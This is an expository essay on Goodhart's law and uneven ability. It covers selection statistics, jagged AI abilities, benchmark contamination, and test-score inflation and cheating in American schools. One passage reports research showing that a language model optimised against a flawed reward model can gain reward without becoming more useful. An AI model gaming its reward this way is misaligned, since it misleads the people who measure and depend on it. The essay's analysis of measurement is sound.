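# Goodhart's Law and the Swiss Cheese Problem in Measuring Intelligence and Knowledge

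## What Goodhart's law says and how ability can have holes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. It comes from economics, and writers have since applied it to citation counts, hospital statistics and, very often, tests. A school, pupil or AI company that works to raise a test score may not improve the underlying ability to the same extent. The related Swiss cheese problem is that ability can have unexpected holes. A person or machine may do well on most tasks of a given kind but fail on one that nobody thought to test, and a good average score does not reveal the failure.

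Both difficulties arise because nobody can observe an ability directly. Psychologists call the ability or knowledge that a test is supposed to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension, a construct. A school arithmetic exam contains perhaps forty of the endless possible problems, and the examiner uses the answers to infer how the student would do on the rest. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Its construct validity is the degree to which it reflects the construct and not something else, such as handwriting speed or familiarity with the layout of the paper. AI developers also rely on proxies when they compare systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

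The examiner's inference is good if the forty problems are a fair sample of arithmetic and the pupil has prepared for arithmetic rather than for those forty problems. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when preparation shifts toward the test. Holes in the pupil's ability can mislead the examiner even if nobody prepares at all, because forty problems cannot cover all of arithmetic.

### From monetary policy to examinations

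Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." For example, suppose economists notice that the quantity of money moves together with total spending. A central bank may then hope to control spending by controlling the quantity of money. But the regularity came from how banks and borrowers behaved before the central bank intervened, and they change their behavior when it does. Critics later cited the law against the Thatcher government, which set targets for the money supply.

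Most people know a shorter version, from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had published on accountability the year before. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also traces it from Goodhart through Hoskin to Strathern. Strathern used exam results as her example, arguing that the more people came to expect an upper second-class degree, the less it helped to distinguish one student from another.

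Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally, because many measures stay useful after they become targets, only less so. How much less useful a test becomes depends a good deal on what caused its scores to diverge from the ability it is meant to measure.

### Four mechanisms

The usual classification comes from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on Garrabrant's earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, a "regulator" cannot see the goal and so sets a cut-off on the proxy, much as a university might admit everyone above a certain mark.

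The regressional variant arises from that cut-off alone. People who score above it are more likely than average to be able, but also more likely to have guessed well or been asked about topics they had revised. Their ability is therefore, on average, somewhat lower than their marks suggest. Any inexact measure has this effect, so Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. It is also the mildest of the four variants. The university should still admit the highest scorers, since their expected ability is still the highest. Someone who knows how noisy the test is can correct for the overestimate, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises as "just use Bayes".

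In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limits. Similarly, five extra marks on an exam usually reflect more knowledge between 40 and 80 per cent, but between 95 and 100 they may only reflect fewer slips, because every candidate in that range finds the hardest question easy. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. An oversimplified rule can also cause extremal failure. Vocabulary rises with reading skill among ordinary readers, but a straight line fitted to their scores could overestimate the reading skill of a Scrabble champion who has memorised the dictionary.

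Causal failure occurs when someone changes a score by means other than changing the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose that pupils' scores on two tests correlate, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that if a teacher then drills the whole class in test-taking, one of the shared causes changes and the two sets of scores are likely to agree less than before. In the extreme case, a teacher alters the marks, which changes the scores without affecting learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same structure in AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a way to recognise causal failure, which goes away if one only selects existing high scorers instead of intervening to raise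 scores.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. If the teacher who alters the marks works under a bonus scheme that somebody else designed, the same act is adversarial, because the teacher wants the bonus but the designer wanted learning. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Campbell's law, about the corruption of social indicators, also belongs here. *Goodhart Taxonomy* regards this mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original statement, which fits the story of the banks and borrowers. Secrecy is one partial defence, and examination boards use it when they lock up their papers until the day of the exam.

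The mechanisms often work together. An AI company may train a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark (causal), try many versions and announce the best score (regressional), and do both because a high ranking attracts customers who want a capable model (adversarial). Only the regressional effect has a simple general formula.

### How far a high score overstates ability

Write M for the score, G for the ability and E for the error, so that M = G + E. Let G and E follow normal distributions (bell curves), let E average zero, and let the two be independent. The variance of the scores is then var(G) + var(E). The covariance between ability and score is just var(G), since the error has no connection with the ability. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line through the two means, with a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor.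 That gives

E[G | M = m] = mean + r(m − mean), where r = var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

The left-hand side is the average ability of everyone who scored m. The slope r, which test theorists call reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability.

If a test has a mean of 50, and ability has a standard deviation of 8 and error one of 6, then r = 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64. Someone who scores 80 is 30 points above the mean, so their predicted ability is 50 + 0.64 × 30 = 69.2. The other 10.8 points are, on average, luck. The abilities of people who score 80 vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 4.8, so only about one in eighty of them has an ability of 80 or more.

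If the same people take a fresh test, meaning a new test of the same content and difficulty whose items they cannot have seen, they will average about 69. Their average falls even though nobody cheated on the original test or forgot anything, because there is no reason for the second set of errors to be as favourable as the first. A fall on a fresh test is therefore weak evidence of gaming if the test-takers were picked for their high scores. The fresh test still gives an unbiased estimate of their ability, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using one proxy to select and another, with independent errors, to measure what was selected.

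Independence is a strong assumption, because able pupils may also get more coaching, which would make error and ability rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the normal case with a covariance c between the two. The slope is then (var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(E) + 2c), which reduces to r when c is zero. With c = 12 in the example above, the slope is 0.61 and a score of 80 predicts 68.4 instead of 69.2, so a moderate dependence barely changes the prediction.

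More noticeably, scores become less informative within the top group. Across the whole population in the example, score and ability correlate at 0.8, but the correlation falls to about 0.48 among the top tenth of scorers, 0.38 among the top hundredth and 0.24 among the top millionth. A ranking of the very best is much less reliable than a ranking of everybody, although a higher score still predicts higher ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination of a weakening correlation and a rising goal the "benign" form of the law.

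The formula applies to selection. It doesn't cover a pupil who moves from 60 to 80 by drilling past papers, because the error in that pupil's score is no longer due to chance.

### When large errors are common

A bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. It keeps the equation M = G + E and varies the tail of the error, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the tail is normal, the correlation at the top fades very slowly, as in the figures just given. If it follows a power law, in which doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed factor, the top of the ranking can fill up with people whose high scores are mostly due to error.

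In their clearest case, ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. Raising the cut-off at first selects better candidates. Past a certain point, the average ability of those who pass begins to fall, and at extreme cut-offs it returns to the average of the whole population. During this decline, scores and ability correlate negatively among those who pass.

This happens because, under a power law, errors larger than some size x exceed it by an average amount proportional to x. Suppose the exponent is 3.5, as in the paper's plots for this case, and the cut-off is 2. Candidates with ability 1 need an error of at least 1 to pass, and those who pass score 2.67 on average. Candidates with ability 0 need an error of at least 2, and those who pass average 3.33. Fewer of the weaker candidates pass, but those who do score higher on average.

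El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn, as a rough estimate, that with errors of this kind a score that correlates at 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than 14 per cent of candidates, and that selecting the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend heavily on the assumed distributions of ability and error. If ability has a heavier tail than the error, the score remains an excellent guide at the very top. In another of their cases, both tails are heavy but the error's is heavier, and the harm begins only at about one candidate in four million.

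Dependence between the error and the goal matters more here than it did under the bell curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so pushing the score up drives the goal toward its minimum. They call this the strong form of the law. Something similar could happen in a school if the weakest pupils had the most reason to cheat.

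There is not much evidence on whether real errors have such tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models, which are programs that learn from human judgments to score a language model's answers. They proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a language model trained to maximize these scores can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than it was before the training, even under a common penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. But the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do harm, and that for general-purpose AI the harmful regime is plausibly the default. The point is certainly hard to locate without knowing the shape of the error, but the measurements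 by Kwa and colleagues do not support the claim that harm is the default.

Exam marks run from 0 to 100, so their errors cannot be unlimited, but a small group of people with very large errors can do similar damage. Suppose 1,000 people have the abilities and errors of the worked example, and ten of them see the questions beforehand and gain 30 points. About six people will then score above 80, five of them from the group that saw the questions. The average ability of the high scorers will be about 58, compared with 71 without the leak. The equivalent for AI systems is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers.

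### Holes and jagged abilities

So far we have treated ability as a single number. That is too simple for the Swiss cheese problem, which is about how ability varies from task to task. A hole is a task that a system fails even though it succeeds at tasks that people find similar or harder. The image suggests a system that succeeds at almost all tasks but has failures that an outsider could not have predicted.

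The wiki entry *Jagged Intelligence* credits the "Swiss-cheese" description of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. The description has little to do with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each slice is a layer of defence and an accident happens when holes in several slices line up.

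The origin of the word "jagged" is better documented. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it through a public exchange on 25 July 2024. Karpathy posted that he had come up with "jagged intelligence" to describe the odd fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and yet "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example, from two days earlier, was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick replied with a link to a September 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others about a "jagged technological frontier", which meant that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem similarly difficult. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it and was now doubting himself.

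People's abilities are uneven too. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) reproduced a drawing of human and artificial intelligence as two spiky outlines and remarked that the human one is jagged in its own way. Jaggedness is therefore best understood as unevenness in a system's abilities relative to the usual human pattern. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell (2026) writes that one skill can often predict ability at similar skills in humans, but does not in current AI.

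Ordinary testing relies on that human regularity more than it may seem. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists summarise much of this correlation with a single statistical dimension, the general factor. An examiner who sees a pupil solve quadratic equations does not go on to ask whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Skipping such easy questions is sensible for pupils, but for a language model it leaves untested the sort of task that the models of 2024 got wrong.

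A longer test may not find the gap either. Suppose a hole covers 1 per cent of the problems in a domain. A test of 100 problems drawn at random has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of missing it. If one problem does fall in the hole, the system loses one mark, which looks the same as an ordinary slip. A score of 95 per cent could mean a small chance of error on every task, or perfect performance on nineteen kinds of task and total failure on the twentieth. The difference matters a great deal to someone who plans to use the system for the twentieth kind. Researchers at Salesforce similarly complain that tracking average performance on hard AI benchmarks obscures how unreliable models can be on simpler tasks that the field considers solved.

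### A toy model of transfer

Both ideas apply when someone trains for a test that covers only part of an ability. Suppose an ability consists of 20 equally important skills, and a student or model has a level of 50 in each. The test covers four of them. Before training, the test average and the true average over all 20 skills are both 50, so the test is a good proxy.

Training now raises the four tested skills by 40 points each, to 90. The other sixteen improve according to transfer, s, which is the share of a gain on tested tasks that also appears on untested tasks. Each of the sixteen rises by 40s points, so the true average becomes (4 × 90 + 16 × (50 + 40s)) / 20 = 58 + 32s.

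| Transfer s | Test average | Each of the other 16 skills | True average | Share of the 40-point rise found across all 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 58 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 70 | 74 | 60% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100% |

The test average is 90 in every row, so it can't be used to tell the rows apart. Where s is 0, the true average has risen by 8 points, and the other 32 are score inflation, the part of a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the ability they are meant to measure. The training has also made the profile jagged, with four values above the other sixteen. Where s is 1, the profile is as flat as it was at the start, and the test average matches the true average.

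Transfer can also be negative. If a school moves hours from the sixteen untested skills to the four tested ones, and each of the sixteen drops by 10 points, then s is −0.25. The true average stays at 50, while the test score is 90.

New items on the same four skills would show whether the student had only memorised the original answers. If so, those skills would still be at 50, and the score would fall back to 50. If the four skills really did improve, the student would score 90 again, whatever happened to the other sixteen. Estimating s therefore takes a test of skills that the training did not target. If those rose from 50 to 60 while the tested skills rose from 50 to 90, s would be 0.25 and the true average would be 66.

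Real skills do not divide into twenty equal parts, and transfer is surely greater between neighbouring skills than between distant ones. An average over the sixteen skills could also hide a hole in one of them.

### Training next to the benchmark

In his review of 2025, published on 19 December that year, Karpathy describes a loss of trust in benchmarks, which he attributes to how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding puzzles, and reward correct answers. He says this method became the major new stage of training in 2025 and produced most of that year's progress in capability. Models improved sharply in and around the domains where programs can check answers.

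Benchmarks need automatic scoring too, so nearly all of them are tasks of this checkable kind. A developer can therefore build a training environment in a benchmark's format, or generate artificial examples in its style, without using the benchmark's own questions. Karpathy thinks that teams in the laboratories inevitably do so. He writes that they build training environments next to the small regions of possible tasks that benchmarks occupy and "grow jaggies to cover them". The slang for optimizing a model toward a benchmark without training on its test items is "benchmaxxing".

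In the toy model, the laboratory has picked out the four tested skills and raised them honestly. A search for leaked questions would turn up nothing, and the model would score 90 again on a fresh test of the same kind. The post contains no measurements, and it leaves open how common the practice is and how large s might be. Karpathy also calls the rewards in this kind of training "non-gameable", which is consistent with his complaint. A program that checks a mathematical answer is hard to fool, so the model does get better at the mathematics it practises, and a benchmark of similar problems records a real gain. His doubt is about everything else people take the score to represent. He asks what it would look like to "crush all the benchmarks" and still fall short of general intelligence.

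## School accountability tests: scores that rose faster than learning

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell, drawing on his work evaluating social programmes, published a warning much like Goodhart's. Campbell's law says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it tracks. He thought achievement tests, one of his examples, could be valuable indicators as long as teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching too.

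Campbell's clearest case came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test, and the contractors replied that their agreed goal was to improve scores on that test. According to Campbell, most people considered this a scandal but disagreed about whether tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests was acceptable. Ordinary test preparation looks more like such tutoring, and the scores alone don't show how much pupils learn from it.

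### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, measured this in an unnamed large, poor urban school district. The district published its schools' results, and people there regarded the test as high-stakes, meaning that scores had consequences for pupils or staff. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C. In 1987 it switched to a similar test, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

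The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national average for the seventh month of third grade, when the district tested, and 0.1 is about one month of schooling.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered within three years. Third-graders' published scores rose by six months between 1987 and 1990, but on the old test, the third-graders of 1990 were four months behind those of 1986.

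Part of the fall in 1987 occurred because Test B's norms were seven years newer than Test C's, and harder. The difference in norms probably explains only a small part of the fall, since converting the 1990 Test C results to newer norms lowers them by just a month or two. The conversion also widens the gap between the two tests in 1990, to about six months in mathematics. At one school the gap was more than three years.

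The same pupils did worse on Test C, which their teachers had not prepared them for, than on Test B. Among roughly 750 who took both in 1990, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally in mathematics on Test B and at the 51st on Test C. The evidence is weaker for reading, where scores never recovered after 1987 and pupils did about equally well on the two tests in 1990.

Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official test. The median pupil scored at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both tests. Lack of effort can't explain much of the gap, and neither can memorised questions, unless the extra practice happened to make up for losing them. The inflated score carried over to new questions of the familiar kind, as in the toy model of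 transfer.

The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as Test B but a different format, including open-ended questions. Such questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers first calibrated the test in two districts where Test B was not high-stakes. Even after that correction, pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics than on Test B, and three months lower in reading. AI researchers later similarly rewrote mathematics benchmarks to check models' scores.

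Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for score inflation is thin and rests partly on an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The anonymity is a real weakness because nobody outside the study can check its results against the district's records. But there was a practical reason for it, as another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political risk of being identified. A single district also can't show how common score inflation is, though the study's several comparisons in mathematics all point the same way.

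### Kentucky's state test

Kentucky's education reform introduced a statewide assessment, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and promised money to schools whose results improved. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported that by December 1997 scores had risen in every content area in elementary, middle and high schools, most of all in reading and mathematics.

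In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of this was real learning. The natural comparison is with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is given to samples of pupils and brings individual schools no rewards. Measured in standard deviations, which put the two tests on a common scale, Kentucky's gains from 1992 to 1996 were larger on KIRIS than on NAEP. A critic of the reform, writing for the Hoover Institution, also noted that Kentucky's scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed flat through the 1990s, while its NAEP scores rose slightly but by less than other states' did. NAEP is a much better check on primary schools than the ACT, which is a poor one because only older pupils take it and many of them are applying to college.

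Even so, the gap between state test and NAEP results can reflect more than score inflation. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) list ten general differences between NAEP and state tests. If a state changes its curriculum and writes a test to match, pupils may really improve at the new material without improving as much at what NAEP covers.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed the first gains at their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Reviewers of the programme wrote in a draft report obtained by Education Week (1998) that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the system.

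Some of the learning was real, though. Kentucky's fourth-graders did better on NAEP's reading test in 1998 than in 1994. The gain was in doubt because some pupils with disabilities had not taken the 1998 test, so a researcher compared them with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test. The gain was statistically significant and as large as first reported, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999).

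### How preparation inflates a score

A school under pressure to raise test scores can move teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones. If the state tests mathematics but not science, moving an hour from science to mathematics will probably improve pupils' mathematics, and the mathematics score may be quite accurate. The score misleads only people who use it to judge the school as a whole, because it doesn't show what happened to science. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) cites studies that documented such shifts away from untested areas.

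Teachers can make the same trade within a subject, and then the subject's own score becomes misleading. Suppose the area question on each year's test shows a rectangle with two sides labelled. A teacher can drill the class to multiply the two numbers. The pupils will get the question right, but many will not be able to work out how much carpet an L-shaped room needs. The test's author meant the question to represent the whole topic of area, and after the drilling it no longer does. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers on the 1991 study, writes in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking.

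Coaching pupils on a test's format can raise their scores without teaching them any of the subject. A multiple-choice test might ask for the solution of 3x + 5 = 20 and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9. A pupil who has learned to try each option in turn can find that 5 works using multiplication and addition but no algebra. The same pupil couldn't use this method on a test that gave no options.

Schools can also change which pupils take the test and their physical condition that day. Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that accountability led schools to place more pupils in special education, that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during official testing periods, and that some tried to give pupils more calories on test days.

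### Cheating in Chicago

The crudest way to raise scores is to change pupils' answers. To estimate how often this happened in Chicago's public schools, Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of it, using the question-by-question answers of pupils in grades 3 to 7 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000.

One was a large gain that disappeared the following year, since pupils whose teacher corrected their answers have learned nothing that will help them on the next test. For each class, the researchers ranked this year's gain, and the same pupils' gain the next year, on a scale from 0 to 1 against other classes. They then calculated

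fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class that ranks at 0.97 one year and 0.05 the next gets 0.94 + 0.90 = 1.84, out of a possible 2. A class with an excellent teacher might also rank at 0.97, but if its pupils make average progress the next year and rank at 0.50, it gets 0.94 + 0.25 = 1.19.

The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions for half the class, leaving a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block least likely to have arisen by chance, given the pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years. They also checked whether answers across the class agreed more than expected, whether the agreement was much stronger on some questions than others, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

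Either sign can have an innocent cause, but in ordinary classes the two are almost unrelated, so Jacob and Levitt could predict how many classes would show both by chance. Among classes with the most suspicious answers, far more than predicted also had suspicious fluctuations. From this excess they estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes a year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they tested the method by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, it caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time.

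Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, and the next year it began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes, but not in average or better ones, where neither penalty was likely.

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

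| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

The suspected classes lost nearly all of their advantage over the average Chicago class, while classes with large gains but normal answers kept almost all of theirs.

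### The case for teaching to a test

The gains in those honest classes give defenders of accountability some support because they were not fraudulent, but the retest was too similar to the official test to show whether coaching had inflated those gains. Jacob and Levitt also cite several studies suggesting that accountability can raise achievement. Kentucky's improvement in reading on NAEP is better evidence, since the state's rewards did not depend on NAEP. However, RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) raised serious questions about the validity of the gains on the Texas test. Most plausibly, accountability produced some learning and a larger rise in scores.

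Defenders also have an argument of principle, which Koretz and colleagues set out fairly in 1991. Teaching to a test is desirable if the test leads teachers to concentrate on the broad knowledge and skills it measures. It becomes a problem only when they concentrate on content specific to the questions.

In the toy model, the test always covered the same four of twenty skills, so drilling them could raise the test average far more than the true one. If the test instead covered four skills drawn at random each year, and nobody knew which in advance, then without transfer, raising any four skills by 40 points would add 8 points to the expected test average, the same as the true gain. To be sure of adding 40 points, a school would have to raise all twenty skills by that much, so preparing students for the test would mean teaching them every skill.

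Real tests are more predictable than that because test-makers need stable content and formats to compare one year with the next, and new questions cost money. Chicago used only three versions of its test between 1993 and 2000. The argument is sound, but it supports broader and less predictable tests, not the ones districts actually gave. It also doesn't address altered answer sheets, for which Jacob and Levitt recommend the kind of security used for college entrance exams. The Fordham Institute reads Campbell as wanting to keep measuring progress while taking concrete steps against manipulation.

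### Grades without an outside test

A university that stops using tests will rely more on school grades to choose among applicants. Teachers award those grades to pupils they know, often under pressure to be generous. The University of California stopped considering scores from the SAT and ACT, the two main American entrance tests, for students entering from 2021 onwards.

UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) found that about one in eight of the freshmen who entered the campus in 2025 had mathematics skills below high-school level, and about one in twelve had skills below middle-school level. The working group first gave the middle-school figure as one in eight too, and corrected it within three weeks.

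Its most famous figure, a nearly thirtyfold rise in the number of freshmen below high-school level from 32 in 2020 to 921 in 2025, partly reflects a change in placement rules. The UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses* explains that in 2024 the university raised the standard for entering one of its precalculus courses, and many students who would previously have taken that course went into a new remedial one instead. The fairer comparison is from 2020 to 2022, when the placement rules did not change and the number still rose twelvefold, from 32 to 390. The share of freshmen who placed anywhere below calculus doubled over the same two years, from 14 to 28 per cent, but had fallen to 16.5 per cent by 2025.

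High-school transcripts gave little sign of the problem. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in Math 2, the lowest remedial course, had a perfect 4.0 average in high-school mathematics. Of the students whose skills were below middle-school level, 42 per cent had completed precalculus or calculus. Between 2020 and 2023, average mathematics grades rose slightly in almost every placement group while students' preparation got worse.

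The correlation between mathematics grades and placement results was only about 0.25, partly because of selection. Grades count heavily in admissions, so nearly everyone who takes the placement exam has good ones, and correlations shrink within a selected group, as in the bell-curve example. Selection does not explain why grades rose while preparation declined.

It is harder to say how much dropping the SAT contributed. Grade inflation was already substantial by 2020, the pandemic set pupils back and led teachers to relax their standards, and in 2022 the campus doubled its intake from under-resourced schools. The working group also admits in a footnote that admissions staff had never used test scores robustly. But the university lost a good check on grades. Its mathematics department had found for more than two decades that the SAT mathematics score and the ACT were equally good predictors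 of placement, and better than anything else in a student's file.

Most of the working group wanted the University of California to consider bringing the tests back. Faculty members cited the findings in a letter in May 2026. In June, UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2026), reported that the university's governing board would hear in July about a faculty review of the testing policy.

### Gaps behind a passing grade

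A pupil can earn a passing grade honestly and still have a serious gap in knowledge. Salman Khan, the founder of the free teaching website Khan Academy, popularised the term "Swiss cheese" for the holes that pupils carry forward when a class moves on before everyone has understood the material. A pass mark of 70 or 80 per cent allows such holes, which cause problems in mathematics because later topics build on earlier ones.

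Suppose a pupil scores 80 per cent on an arithmetic test, and all the questions she missed were about fractions. She passes, and the class moves on to equations. She can solve 3x + 4 = 19, which involves only whole numbers, but not x/3 + x/4 = 7, because she can't add a third and a quarter. She may score close to zero on equations of this kind, and her teacher will probably think she has trouble with algebra. A classmate who also scored 80 per cent, but through scattered slips, would get most of these equations right.

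Tutors at UC San Diego described students very much like her. One said Math 2 students seemed to understand algebra with integers but could not do any with fractions, and that students who had asked no questions before fractions came up then became completely lost. These are a few tutors' impressions, but in 2023 the mathematics department also gave 138 Math 2 students an anonymous test of material from grades 1 to 8 and found many severe gaps going back to middle and elementary school.

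Khan's remedy is mastery learning, in which pupils stay on a topic until they master it, however long that takes. This should close the gaps that a teacher knows about. But deciding when a pupil has mastered a topic usually involves another test, which can also miss gaps. Students in Math 2 worked through exercises at their own pace in a program called ALEKS. One tutor noticed that most of them did not know that a − b equals −b + a, and that ALEKS had no problems that would have revealed this.

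## IQ tests: practice effects and the rise in scores across generations

An IQ test takes about an hour, during which the test-taker defines words, completes patterns and solves number puzzles. Psychologists use the total score to predict how the same person will do at tasks the test leaves out. People expect less of a school exam, which samples a syllabus, and few would expect an arithmetic mark to show how well a pupil defines words.

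### The general factor and g loadings

The prediction is possible because people's scores correlate even on tasks that seem to have little in common, such as defining words and completing patterns. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a simple model of these correlations. As van der Ven and Gremmen explain, Spearman divided each test into a general factor, g, shared by all the tests, and a specific factor, s, unique to that test.

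A test's g loading is its correlation with g. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, pattern completion 0.7, and timed symbol copying 0.5. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The correlations are then 0.56 between vocabulary and pattern completion, 0.40 between vocabulary and symbol copying, and 0.35 between pattern completion and symbol copying.

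Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they infer each test's loading from the correlations between tests. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading. So 64 per cent of the variation in vocabulary scores is associated with g, compared with 25 per cent for symbol copying. Factor analysis extends this to many tests at once by finding the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations.

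A single short test is a weak predictor of anything else. Two subtests that each load 0.7 on g correlate at only 0.49. But the total of ten such subtests correlates at about 0.95 with g, because the specific factors largely cancel out. It correlates at about 0.67 with an eleventh task of the same kind outside the test. More than half of the variation on that task is still unexplained, so a person with a high IQ can have a serious weakness somewhere.

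All of this describes differences between people. It doesn't show whether AI benchmarks share a general factor, or that someone who memorises a list of words will get better at completing patterns. It is also uncertain what g consists of. According to van der Ven and Gremmen, Spearman considered general intelligence, the power of attention and mental energy as explanations, and never quite gave up the idea that many unidentified factors might be involved.

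### What practice does to a score

People who take an IQ test twice usually do better the second time. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review of ways to produce test questions by computer, cites several meta-analyses that found average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15, so these gains are about six points and a little over three.

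Remembering the answers can explain the difference between the two figures, but not the three points that people gain on an alternate version. When the new questions differ from the old ones only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as on the identical test. They seem to learn how a type of puzzle works, as the pupils in Koretz's district learned a style of question. The gain is largest when the second test follows soon after the first, but some of it remains after several years. It also grows with further attempts. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes a meta-analysis by Scharfen and colleagues in which scores rose until the third attempt and then levelled off.

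Gains can be larger when a lot depends on the result. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* reports that candidates for medical school in Australia and New Zealand improved by about two fifths of a standard deviation when they first resat the UMAT, an admission test. Candidates who resat a medical entrance test in Belgium gained half a standard deviation on its cognitive ability section and a third on its science section. People tend to resit an exam after an unlucky result, though, so their scores would probably have risen a little even without practice.

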